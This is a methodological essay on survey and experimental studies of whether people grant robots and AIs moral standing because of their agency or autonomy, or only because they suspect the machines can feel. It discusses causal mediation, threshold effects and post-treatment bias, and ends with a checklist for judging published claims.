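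On the question about punishment, which doesn't presuppose suffering, adults did think that people who mistreated the robot deserved more punishment than people who mistreated the bear, by 0.56 points. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, this difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps adults think that mistreating something that plans and communicates is wrong even if it feels nothing. But robots also cost more than toy bears and resemble people more in what they can do, and either fact could explain the difference. It would help to replace the bear with an equally expensive robot that has little agency.

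Children's answers are harder to use for this purpose because the children attributed both more agency and more experience to the robot than to the bear. Changes with age are more informative. In further studies with children (415 in total), Reinecke and colleagues found that older children were more likely to deny that robots have experiences and granted them less moral standing. Adults rated the robot's agency somewhat lower than the children in the first study did, but its experience far lower. If people's concern for robots depended mainly on agency, we might expect that concern to decline less with age than it does.

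This fits the idea that children care about robots because they believe robots can feel, and stop caring as they lose that belief. But older children also learn that robots are manufactured, that people own them and that adults don't usually apologise to them. Any of these lessons could reduce both a child's concern for robots and her belief in their feelings.

### When concern comes before the belief

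People may also attribute a capacity to something because they already care about it, or deny the capacity because they don't want to care. According to *Animal Images Database*, people who are motivated to eat animals often deny that the animals can think and feel. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correlation alone whether people's beliefs about minds shaped their moral views or the other way around.

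Something similar could happen with machines. The owner of a robot puppy has a reason to believe that it enjoys being with her, and a firm that wants to replace its warehouse robots has a reason to regard them as equipment. Stories in which people harm or help robots can also change the mental capacities that readers attribute to the robots, so affection or indifference could plausibly do the same in real life.

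Reverse causation could exaggerate the effect of sentience or agency. People who grow fond of a robot may start to believe that it feels, which would make sentience seem to matter more than it does. If they are embarrassed to say that it feels and describe it as clever and independent instead, the study will overstate the effect of agency.

In other cases, a third factor influences both judgments. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, vegans and vegetarians attributed greater mental capacities to most kinds of animals than meat-eaters did. In a second study, they attributed more moral standing to animals and distinguished less between animals people like, such as rabbits, and those they dislike, such as rats. If a researcher puts everyone in one analysis, ratings of mind and moral standing will be correlated partly because vegans and vegetarians give high ratings on both.

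Enthusiasm for technology may play the same role in studies of AI. Ladak and colleagues found that people more familiar with AI attributed more moral patiency to it, but accounting for familiarity left the effects of agency and experience unchanged at 0.20 and 0.43. They also cite evidence that identifying as a science-fiction fan affects moral attributions to AIs. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each participant's ratings with their own average, so that a tendency to rate every robot highly no longer affects the result. This doesn't remove the effect of particular attachments, such as a fondness for one robot puppy.

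### Asking which capacities matter

In principle, direct questions avoid collinearity between capacities. A participant can say that feeling matters and planning doesn't, even if she has never encountered something that plans but can't feel. But her answer depends on what she thinks the words mean, and on whether she can judge a general principle without a specific case to consider.

In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) combined three kinds of question, presumably because each has different weaknesses. Participants answered direct questions about whether moral status requires consciousness, decided what to do in moral dilemmas, and said which of various entities they thought were conscious and which had moral status. According to their data explorer, the researchers surveyed 1,143 people, explored 30% of the answers, and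 kept the rest for a preregistered test, one whose plan they had recorded in advance. They then replicated the main findings with another 350 people.

Participants' judgments of consciousness and moral status were strongly related, but they attributed moral status to some entities without attributing consciousness to them, and denied moral status to others that they considered conscious. This is evidence against the claim that the public holds a strict form of Chalmers's view, on which consciousness is both necessary and sufficient for moral status.

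The same answers are weaker evidence about sentience, partly because some people take "conscious" to mean self-aware. A participant who uses the word this way, and thinks that an ant can feel pain but isn't aware of itself, will say that the ant has moral status but isn't conscious. Her answer will count as evidence that consciousness isn't necessary for moral status. Another participant may deny moral status to a creature that sees colours but feels nothing good or bad, and his answer will count as evidence that consciousness isn't sufficient. Both participants could still agree entirely with Singer that only sentience matters.

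According to an earlier abstract, the study was also meant to test whether participants distinguish the contribution of consciousness from those of cognition and valence (whether experiences feel good or bad). This is the right comparison for separating Chalmers's view from Smithies's. But using different words is enough only if participants understand the difference, and in the pilot studies for the Corion experiments, people defined sentience partly as thinking, awareness and consciousness. It would be clearer to describe a Vulcan and ask whether destroying it could be wrong.

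Hirschhorn and colleagues also found that participants fell into distinct decision profiles, which their personal backgrounds helped to predict. Any method that reports averages can hide such differences. The agency effect of 0.20 in the survey by Ladak and colleagues might mean that nearly everyone gives agency a little weight, or that a fifth of participants add a full point of moral patiency for each point of agency while the rest ignore it. In the second case, a sizeable minority would agree with something like Kagan's view, and the average would describe neither group. Researchers can check by estimating the effect separately for each participant, but this requires many ratings per person. Participants in the 26-entity survey rated about seven AIs each, which is too few for reliable individual estimates.

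### Experience as a condition in the question

A direct question can also assume the answer to the dispute. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They counted both perceiving and feeling as subjective experience, so a system with only visual experiences would qualify. They asked how confident people would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before granting it some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among the researchers.

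Someone who believes planning is enough for moral standing can't easily say so in reply to that question. She could answer 0%, but so could someone who thinks even a tiny risk of suffering deserves attention. The researchers also asked which rights and protections an AI should have if people were confident that it had subjective experience. Respondents tended to agree that it should be respected and protected by law, and were least supportive of giving it autonomy, political rights or rights to computing resources. We can't tell how much the subjective experience contributed to these answers without the same questions about an AI that has none.

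The survey does provide evidence that many people don't consider subjective experience a sufficient reason to protect an AI. Both groups were largely divided on whether to protect the welfare of AIs with subjective experience for the AIs' own sake, and support for protecting such AIs was closer to support for protecting businesses than for protecting animals. Some respondents may have been thinking of systems that see but don't suffer. Others may have doubted that a machine could have experiences, even if the question asked them to assume it could.

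Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AIs could match humans at various tasks without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. A majority of the AI researchers didn't think it was necessary for any of the tasks. Members of the public may therefore take an AI's abilities as a sign of experience more readily than researchers do. If so, repeating the crossed experiments with both groups would help test whether people value planning only as a sign of feeling. If they do, planning should raise the researchers' moral ratings less than the public's. If it raised both groups' ratings equally, that explanation would be less convincing, though a researcher can consistently think that an ability doesn't require experience but makes it more likely.

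At the start of the survey, before defining subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents which mental capacities they thought consciousness, sentience and agency require. The answers show what people mean by these words rather than what they value, but they could help researchers interpret other answers. For example, someone who says that only sentient machines matter may still give weight to planning if she thinks sentience requires it.

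### Whether people know their own reasons

Even with perfect definitions, participants may be wrong about what influences them. Mazor and colleagues found that people who had to choose between otherwise similar groups of aliens preferred to save those with red blood, but probably few of them would list blood colour as a reason for moral standing. Participants may also give the reason that sounds more respectable, such as "it can suffer" rather than "it looks like me".

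The answers about confidence in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues may have this problem. If people really needed to be about 65% confident that an AI had subjective experience before they cared about it, a slight suspicion of feeling could not explain much of their concern for robots. But participants in Caviola's game often gave up money to spare a chatbot even though they rated its capacity to suffer very low, and some may have been acting on a suspicion far weaker than the confidence they would say they needed in a survey. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who haven't thought much about the subject may give unstable answers, and that survey answers may not match behaviour.

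A list of possible reasons should also include some that aren't about capacities. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* includes the pragmatic argument that robots should have rights simply because they play a significant role in society. If a questionnaire offers only intelligence, consciousness and the ability to suffer, people who accept the pragmatic argument have to pick a reason they don't hold.

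After a conjoint experiment, researchers could ask participants how much each feature mattered and compare their answers with their choices. Suppose a participant reports that only feeling mattered, but she nearly always protected the self-directed robot when both robots in a pair had the same capacity to feel. She may have used self-direction to break ties and thought it too minor to mention, or it may have influenced her without her noticing. Asking her to choose again, with the option of protecting both robots equally, would help to show which. If she treats them equally, self-direction was probably a tie-breaker. If she still favours the self-directed robot, her choices are evidence that self-direction matters to her, despite what she reported.

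## Checking whether suspected sentience explains the result

A story can state that a robot feels nothing, but participants may doubt it. Some may think the engineers in the story could have missed something. Others may accept the statement at first and forget it once the robot is in danger. People can't always report their own reasons reliably, so participants may not know whether suspecting that the robot could feel influenced them. Researchers therefore also have to look for that suspicion in the data.

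### Fixing the text or fixing the belief

A test of whether people value autonomy apart from sentience should measure a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect autonomy would have if everyone held the same belief about the machine's feelings. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a participant's moral rating, where *a* is 1 if the machine is autonomous and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is the participant's belief that it can feel. The effect is

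E[*Y*(1, *b*) − *Y*(0, *b*)].

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out that the effect can differ from one value of *b* to another. Autonomy might add 10 points when everyone is certain that the machine feels nothing, but only 2 when everyone is certain that it suffers. A claim that people value autonomy in unfeeling machines is about the effect when *b* is zero.

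Experimenters can't set *b*. They can only choose the text, and each reader then forms a belief, *B*(1) for the autonomous machine or *B*(0) for the other one. What the experiment measures is therefore

E[*Y*(1, *B*(1)) − *Y*(0, *B*(0))],

which is the right quantity only if both beliefs are zero. If readers suspect more feeling in the autonomous machine, some of the difference may come from that suspicion. If they think that each machine has a 20% chance of feeling, the suspicion can't explain the difference, but they may value autonomy only in things that might feel.

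The fourth Corion experiment varied autonomy and sentience independently. Describing Corion as autonomous raised belief in its sentience about a tenth as much as describing it as sentient did, and Pauketat and colleagues found no sign that this effect was smaller when the text denied sentience. If the sentience text raised the ratings by 63 points out of 100, as in their second experiment, autonomy raised them by about 6. Denying sentience therefore left belief in the sentience of the autonomous and non-autonomous Corion close but not equal.

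### A straight-line estimate

The first two Corion experiments, which each varied one capacity, allow a rough estimate of how much of the result inferred sentience could explain. The estimate uses the averages and confidence intervals published by Pauketat and colleagues, but it doesn't appear in their paper.

1. In Experiment 2, the sentience text raised perceived sentience by 63 points and ratings of deserved treatment by about 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Each point of perceived sentience was therefore worth about 0.34 / 63 = 0.0054.
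2. In Experiment 1, the autonomy text raised perceived sentience by about 30 points. At the same rate, this would raise deserved treatment by 30 × 0.0054 = 0.16.
3. The autonomy text actually raised deserved treatment by about 0.63, so inferred sentience explains about a quarter of its effect.

The 0.34 estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.69. Inferred sentience would account for 0.33 of the 0.63, or about half, at the upper limit and for nothing at the lower limit. The part of the effect not explained by inferred sentience is 0.47, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.9 that allows for error in both experiments. By the same calculation, inferred sentience accounts for about a third of autonomy's effect on answers to the fairness questions, or two-thirds at the upper limit.

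All of this rests on several assumptions:

- Each extra point of perceived sentience adds the same amount of moral concern, whether it takes a participant from 0 to 1 or from 70 to 71.
- The sentience text changed moral ratings only by changing perceived sentience.
- A rating means the same thing in both experiments. Participants in Experiment 2 could copy their answers from the text, while those in Experiment 1 had to draw their own conclusions. If people act more on their own conclusions, the estimate is too low.
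- The 30 points are about feeling. Some of them may only reflect a belief that Corion can detect a breeze.
- The participants in the two experiments, who were different people, would have responded to the same beliefs in the same way.

The second assumption is false, since the sentience text also raised perceived autonomy by 37 points. We can allow for this by giving a point of perceived autonomy its own value, *v*, and a point of perceived sentience another, *s*:

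63*v* + 30*s* = 0.63 (Experiment 1)

37*v* + 63*s* = 0.34 (Experiment 2)

The solution is *v* = 0.010 and *s* = −0.001, so perceived sentience would have essentially no effect, and the sentience text would have worked only by making Corion seem autonomous. That is hard to believe, because in Experiment 4 the sentience text clearly increased moral concern even when participants read that Corion had no autonomy. These experiments can't support an exact figure, but if the effects are linear, inferred sentience probably explains between none and half of autonomy's effect on deserved treatment, and perhaps somewhat more of its effect on fairness.

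### When a slight suspicion is enough

There is no good reason to think that concern for an AI rises linearly with the perceived chance that it can feel. A participant gives up nothing by agreeing that AIs deserve respect, so a 5% chance that they can feel may be enough for her to agree, and a 90% chance may add little. If autonomy makes participants think sentience even slightly more likely, that could then explain its whole effect. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

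| | Neither | Autonomy only | Sentience only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Corion can feel | 1% | 8% | 80% | 85% |
| Concern, if it is proportional to that chance | 0.5 | 4 | 40 | 42.5 |
| Concern, if any chance above 5% earns full protection | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Concern, if either capacity is enough by itself | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Experiment 4 produced roughly the pattern in the last two rows. Ratings of deserved treatment were 0.40 standard deviations higher for a Corion with only autonomy than for one with neither capacity, 0.43 higher for one with only sentience, and 0.52 higher for one with both. People who share Kagan's view would give such answers, but so would people who care only about suffering and set a very low threshold.

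Autonomy raised perceived sentience by 6 points, while the sentience text raised it by about 63. For the threshold explanation to hold, the 6-point rise would have to produce more than nine-tenths as much concern as the 63-point rise. This is possible if autonomy made almost everyone slightly suspect that Corion could feel. But the average would also rise by 6 points if one participant in ten became fairly convinced of this and the rest didn't change their minds. In that case, autonomy would have moved only a tenth of participants across the threshold, and suspicion would explain only a small part of the effect. Pauketat and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could look at the individual ratings.

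A very low threshold is also a problem because it leaves fewer people whom a description of autonomy could push past it. In Experiment 2, participants who read that Corion was not sentient, and read nothing about autonomy, still gave it an average sentience rating of 6, so some of them would already have crossed such a threshold.

An experiment could test the threshold explanation by varying the chance of feeling in a robot with no autonomy. Participants would read that the staff-directed warehouse robot certainly feels nothing, has a 5% chance of feeling, has a 50% chance of feeling, or certainly feels. If the threshold explanation is right, most of the increase in concern should come between no chance and a 5% chance. If most of it comes above 5%, a slight suspicion of feeling is not enough to explain why people protect self-directed robots. Participants may also find a stated chance easier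 to accept than a claim that the robot certainly feels nothing, because it leaves room for their doubts.

### Asking about the suspicion

Researchers often use comprehension questions to check that participants have read a story properly. "According to the story, can the robot feel pain?" works well for this, but a participant can correctly answer "no" and still think the robot can feel pain. Researchers should separately ask participants what they themselves believe.

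That question should ask for a probability. Pauketat and colleagues asked to what extent Corion had capacities such as feeling pain, from "not at all" to "very much". A participant who is sure that Corion feels faint discomfort could answer 10, and so could one who thinks there is a 10% chance that it feels agony. Asking "What is the chance that this robot can feel any pain or pleasure?" avoids this ambiguity. If the threshold might be low, the response options should distinguish between no chance at all, less than 1 in 1,000, less than 1 in 100, and so on. Otherwise, people with a slight suspicion will round it down to zero.

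These answers also depend on when researchers ask the question. Asking before the story can change how participants react to it, but asking afterwards means the story can influence their answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Participants can't have suspicions about a particular robot until they read about it, so that question has to come after the story. Researchers could randomize whether it comes before or after the moral questions, to see whether thinking about pain changes the moral ratings.

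Participants already have general beliefs about machines before they read the story, and researchers could measure these beliefs days earlier in a survey that seems unrelated. As in a conjoint experiment, the most useful participants are those who are certain that no machine could ever feel anything, because suspected sentience can't easily explain an effect of autonomy on their ratings. If they make up 44% of the sample, as in the study that Caviola reports, a researcher who wants 100 of them in each cell has to recruit about 230 people per cell. A null result among these participants would be harder to interpret, because people who rule out feelings in machines may also care less about machines for other reasons.

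### Mediation and sensitivity analysis

Mediation analysis tries to divide autonomy's effect on moral concern into an indirect part, which works by changing beliefs about sentience, and a direct part, which doesn't. In a common version, the researcher estimates how much autonomy raises perceived sentience, then how much moral concern rises with perceived sentience among people who read the same text. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect part. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls these parts natural effects, because participants keep whatever belief the text gives them. The two parts add up to the total effect.

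Pauketat and colleagues ran exploratory analyses of this general kind on Experiment 4. They conclude that perceived autonomy and sentience help to explain moral consideration, and later that perceived sentience explained it. So although they produced the best evidence for an effect of autonomy without sentience, they do not claim that suspected sentience played no part.

Researchers can randomly assign which text a participant reads, but not how much feeling she sees in Corion. People who tend to treat objects as if they were human may both imagine feelings in Corion and want to protect it. The analysis will then attribute some of that tendency's influence to perceived sentience. The results are valid only if the researcher has accounted for every shared cause of perceived sentience and moral concern. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) notes that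 many researchers are sceptical of this assumption. Pauketat and colleagues measured the tendency to humanise things and belief in machine souls in their first two experiments, but not in the two that varied both capacities.

Such common causes can matter a good deal. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* reports that when researchers adjusted a mediation analysis for participants' general moral concern, the indirect effects in one study fell by about a third. Suspicions of sentience that participants don't report cause the opposite error, because the analysis will attribute their influence to autonomy itself.

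A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. For the autonomy-only effect of 0.40 in Experiment 4, we can estimate how much suspicion of sentience participants would have to be hiding to explain the result. If the effect is proportional to the increase in belief in sentience, autonomy would have to raise that belief by 93% (0.40 / 0.43) as much as the sentience text did. That is about 58 points, but the ratings rose by only about 6. Even using the ends of the confidence intervals that most favour the suspicion explanation, the required increase is about 27 points. It seems unlikely that participants hid that much suspicion, but the analysis doesn't rule out the threshold explanation, which requires much less.

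Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, developed a test that doesn't assume a straight line or the absence of common causes. It asks whether a treatment could have worked entirely through one belief or behaviour. Suppose 100 people read about each warehouse robot and give these answers:

| | Staff-directed | Self-directed |
|---|---|---|
| See no chance that the robot feels | 60 | 45 |
| See no chance, and say that destroying it would wrong it | 12 | 20 |

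This check assumes that self-direction never makes anyone less likely to suspect that the robot can feel. The 45 people who see no chance of feeling in the self-directed robot would then have seen none in the staff-directed one either. If self-direction matters only because it suggests feeling, it can't have changed these people's moral answers, so no more than 12 of them should say that destroying the robot would wrong it. But 20 do, so at least 8 of the 45, or 18%, must have changed their answer for another reason.

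Kwon and Roth applied the test to an experiment in which Saudi men learned that other men were more open to women working than they had thought. The men who learned this were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service, and their wives were more likely to apply for jobs later. The service didn't explain all of the increase in applications. Some women would not have been signed up whether or not their husbands received the information, and Kwon and Roth estimate that it still led at least 11% of these women to apply for jobs.

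In a study of robots, the test would work even if concern depended on a threshold, but people who answer zero would need to have no suspicion at all that the robot is sentient. If someone rounds 2% down to zero, self-direction could raise her suspicion without changing her answer. The test also assumes that self-direction never reduces suspicion, which would be false if it made a robot seem like a cold calculator to some people. Kwon and Roth's method can allow for a limited number of such people, but allowing for more weakens the conclusion.

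### Comparing results with and without the denial

Researchers can also tell some participants that the machine can't feel, tell others nothing about feeling, and compare autonomy's effect in the two groups. Acharya and colleagues call the difference the eliminated effect. If autonomy matters mainly because it suggests feeling, a believable denial should eliminate most of its effect.

The Corion experiments allow a rough version of this comparison, because Experiment 1 did not mention sentience and the later experiments denied it in half their versions. The table gives autonomy's effects in standard deviations. The figures for perceived sentience in Experiments 3 and 4 are averages over the versions that denied sentience and those that affirmed it.

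| Effect of autonomy on | Sentience not mentioned (Experiment 1) | Sentience denied (Experiment 3) | Sentience denied (Experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived sentience | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Deserved treatment of AIs | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Fairness towards AIs | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Specifying whether Corion was sentient removed about four-fifths of autonomy's effect on perceived sentience, but denying sentience removed at most a quarter of autonomy's effect on the moral ratings. This is hard to explain if moral ratings rose linearly with perceived sentience. We would expect it if people value autonomy itself, or if even a slight suspicion of sentience is enough to affect their moral ratings.

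The comparison has a wide margin of error. For deserved treatment, the eliminated effect in Experiment 4 is 0.04, give or take about 0.29, so the denial could have removed as much as three-quarters of the original effect. The experiments were also run at different times, and Pauketat and colleagues think news about ChatGPT may have changed some reactions between Experiments 2 and 3. A better test would randomly assign participants in the same study to a version with or without the denial.

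Large samples would be necessary because eliminated effects are unstable. Aklin and colleagues compared three samples of people who judged imaginary candidates for mayor. The effects of the candidates' features correlated above 0.90 between samples, but the eliminated effects correlated at only 0.45 to 0.59.

A small eliminated effect can also be misleading if participants ignore the denial, because they will draw the same inferences in both groups. Or the denial could make autonomy matter more, which would offset the loss of inferred sentience and leave autonomy's total effect almost unchanged. Acharya and colleagues found that added information can strengthen an effect in this way when they studied support for attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They expected information about the threat to explain some of people's reluctance to attack democracies, but the effect of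 democracy more than doubled when participants received that information.

The method also assumes that the denial affects moral ratings only through beliefs about feeling. Participants who read that a robot has no feelings may guess that the study is about feelings and give them more weight than usual. Telling the other group an equally prominent but irrelevant fact, such as that the robot cannot swim, would keep the descriptions equally long but would not prevent this.

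### Why researchers should keep the disbelievers

Dropping everyone who thought that a robot described as unfeeling might feel can bias the result in any direction, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment makes the groups similar, but if the description affects who believes that the robot cannot feel, the people left in one group are different kinds of people from those left in the other.

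Suppose that self-direction has no effect on moral concern. In each group of 100, 60 people are sceptical of machine feelings and rate the wrongness of destroying the robot at 20, while 40 people are fond of machines and rate it at 50. The average is 32 in both groups. Everyone believes that the staff-directed robot can't feel, but half of the people who are fond of machines doubt this about the self-directed one. If the researcher drops those 20, the average for the self-directed robot is

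(60 × 20 + 20 × 50) / 80 = 27.5.

Self-direction now appears to reduce concern by 4.5 points. The error would go the other way if the doubters feared conscious machines and gave them low ratings. Excluding equal numbers from each group wouldn't solve the problem, since the people excluded could still differ between groups.

Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the bias in an experiment about an American judge. Some participants read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in her current post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But when the researchers looked only at people who placed her politics close to their own, the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. Among the others, it seemed to lower support by 0.46. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after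 reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found that nearly half dropped participants or adjusted the results based on something the experiment could have changed. Adjusting for perceived sentience in a regression causes the same problem as dropping people. The safest main result is the difference between everyone who read one description and everyone who read the other, and researchers can report participants' beliefs alongside it. Attention checks are fine if they come before the description.

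### Judging a published claim

Someone who reads that people value a capacity in machines apart from sentience can check the claim in the following order:

1. Find the two versions that deny feeling and differ only in the capacity. If the study reports only an average over sentient and non-sentient machines, calculate the difference between these two versions from the published figures, or treat the claim as untested.
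2. Read both versions in full. The denial should cover pleasure and pain, and nothing else in the story should contradict it.
3. Look up how likely participants thought it was that each of the two machines could feel. An average over all the versions can hide a difference between these two.
4. Check whether the researchers removed anyone because of an answer given after the story. If they did, rely on the results for all participants.
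5. Work out how much hidden suspicion would explain the effect, first on a straight line and then on the assumption that a slight suspicion is enough.
6. Look for a result that suspicion would struggle to produce, such as an equally large effect among people who had earlier ruled out feelings in any machine. Without one, the study supports only the claim that describing the capacity increases moral concern even when the text denies feeling.
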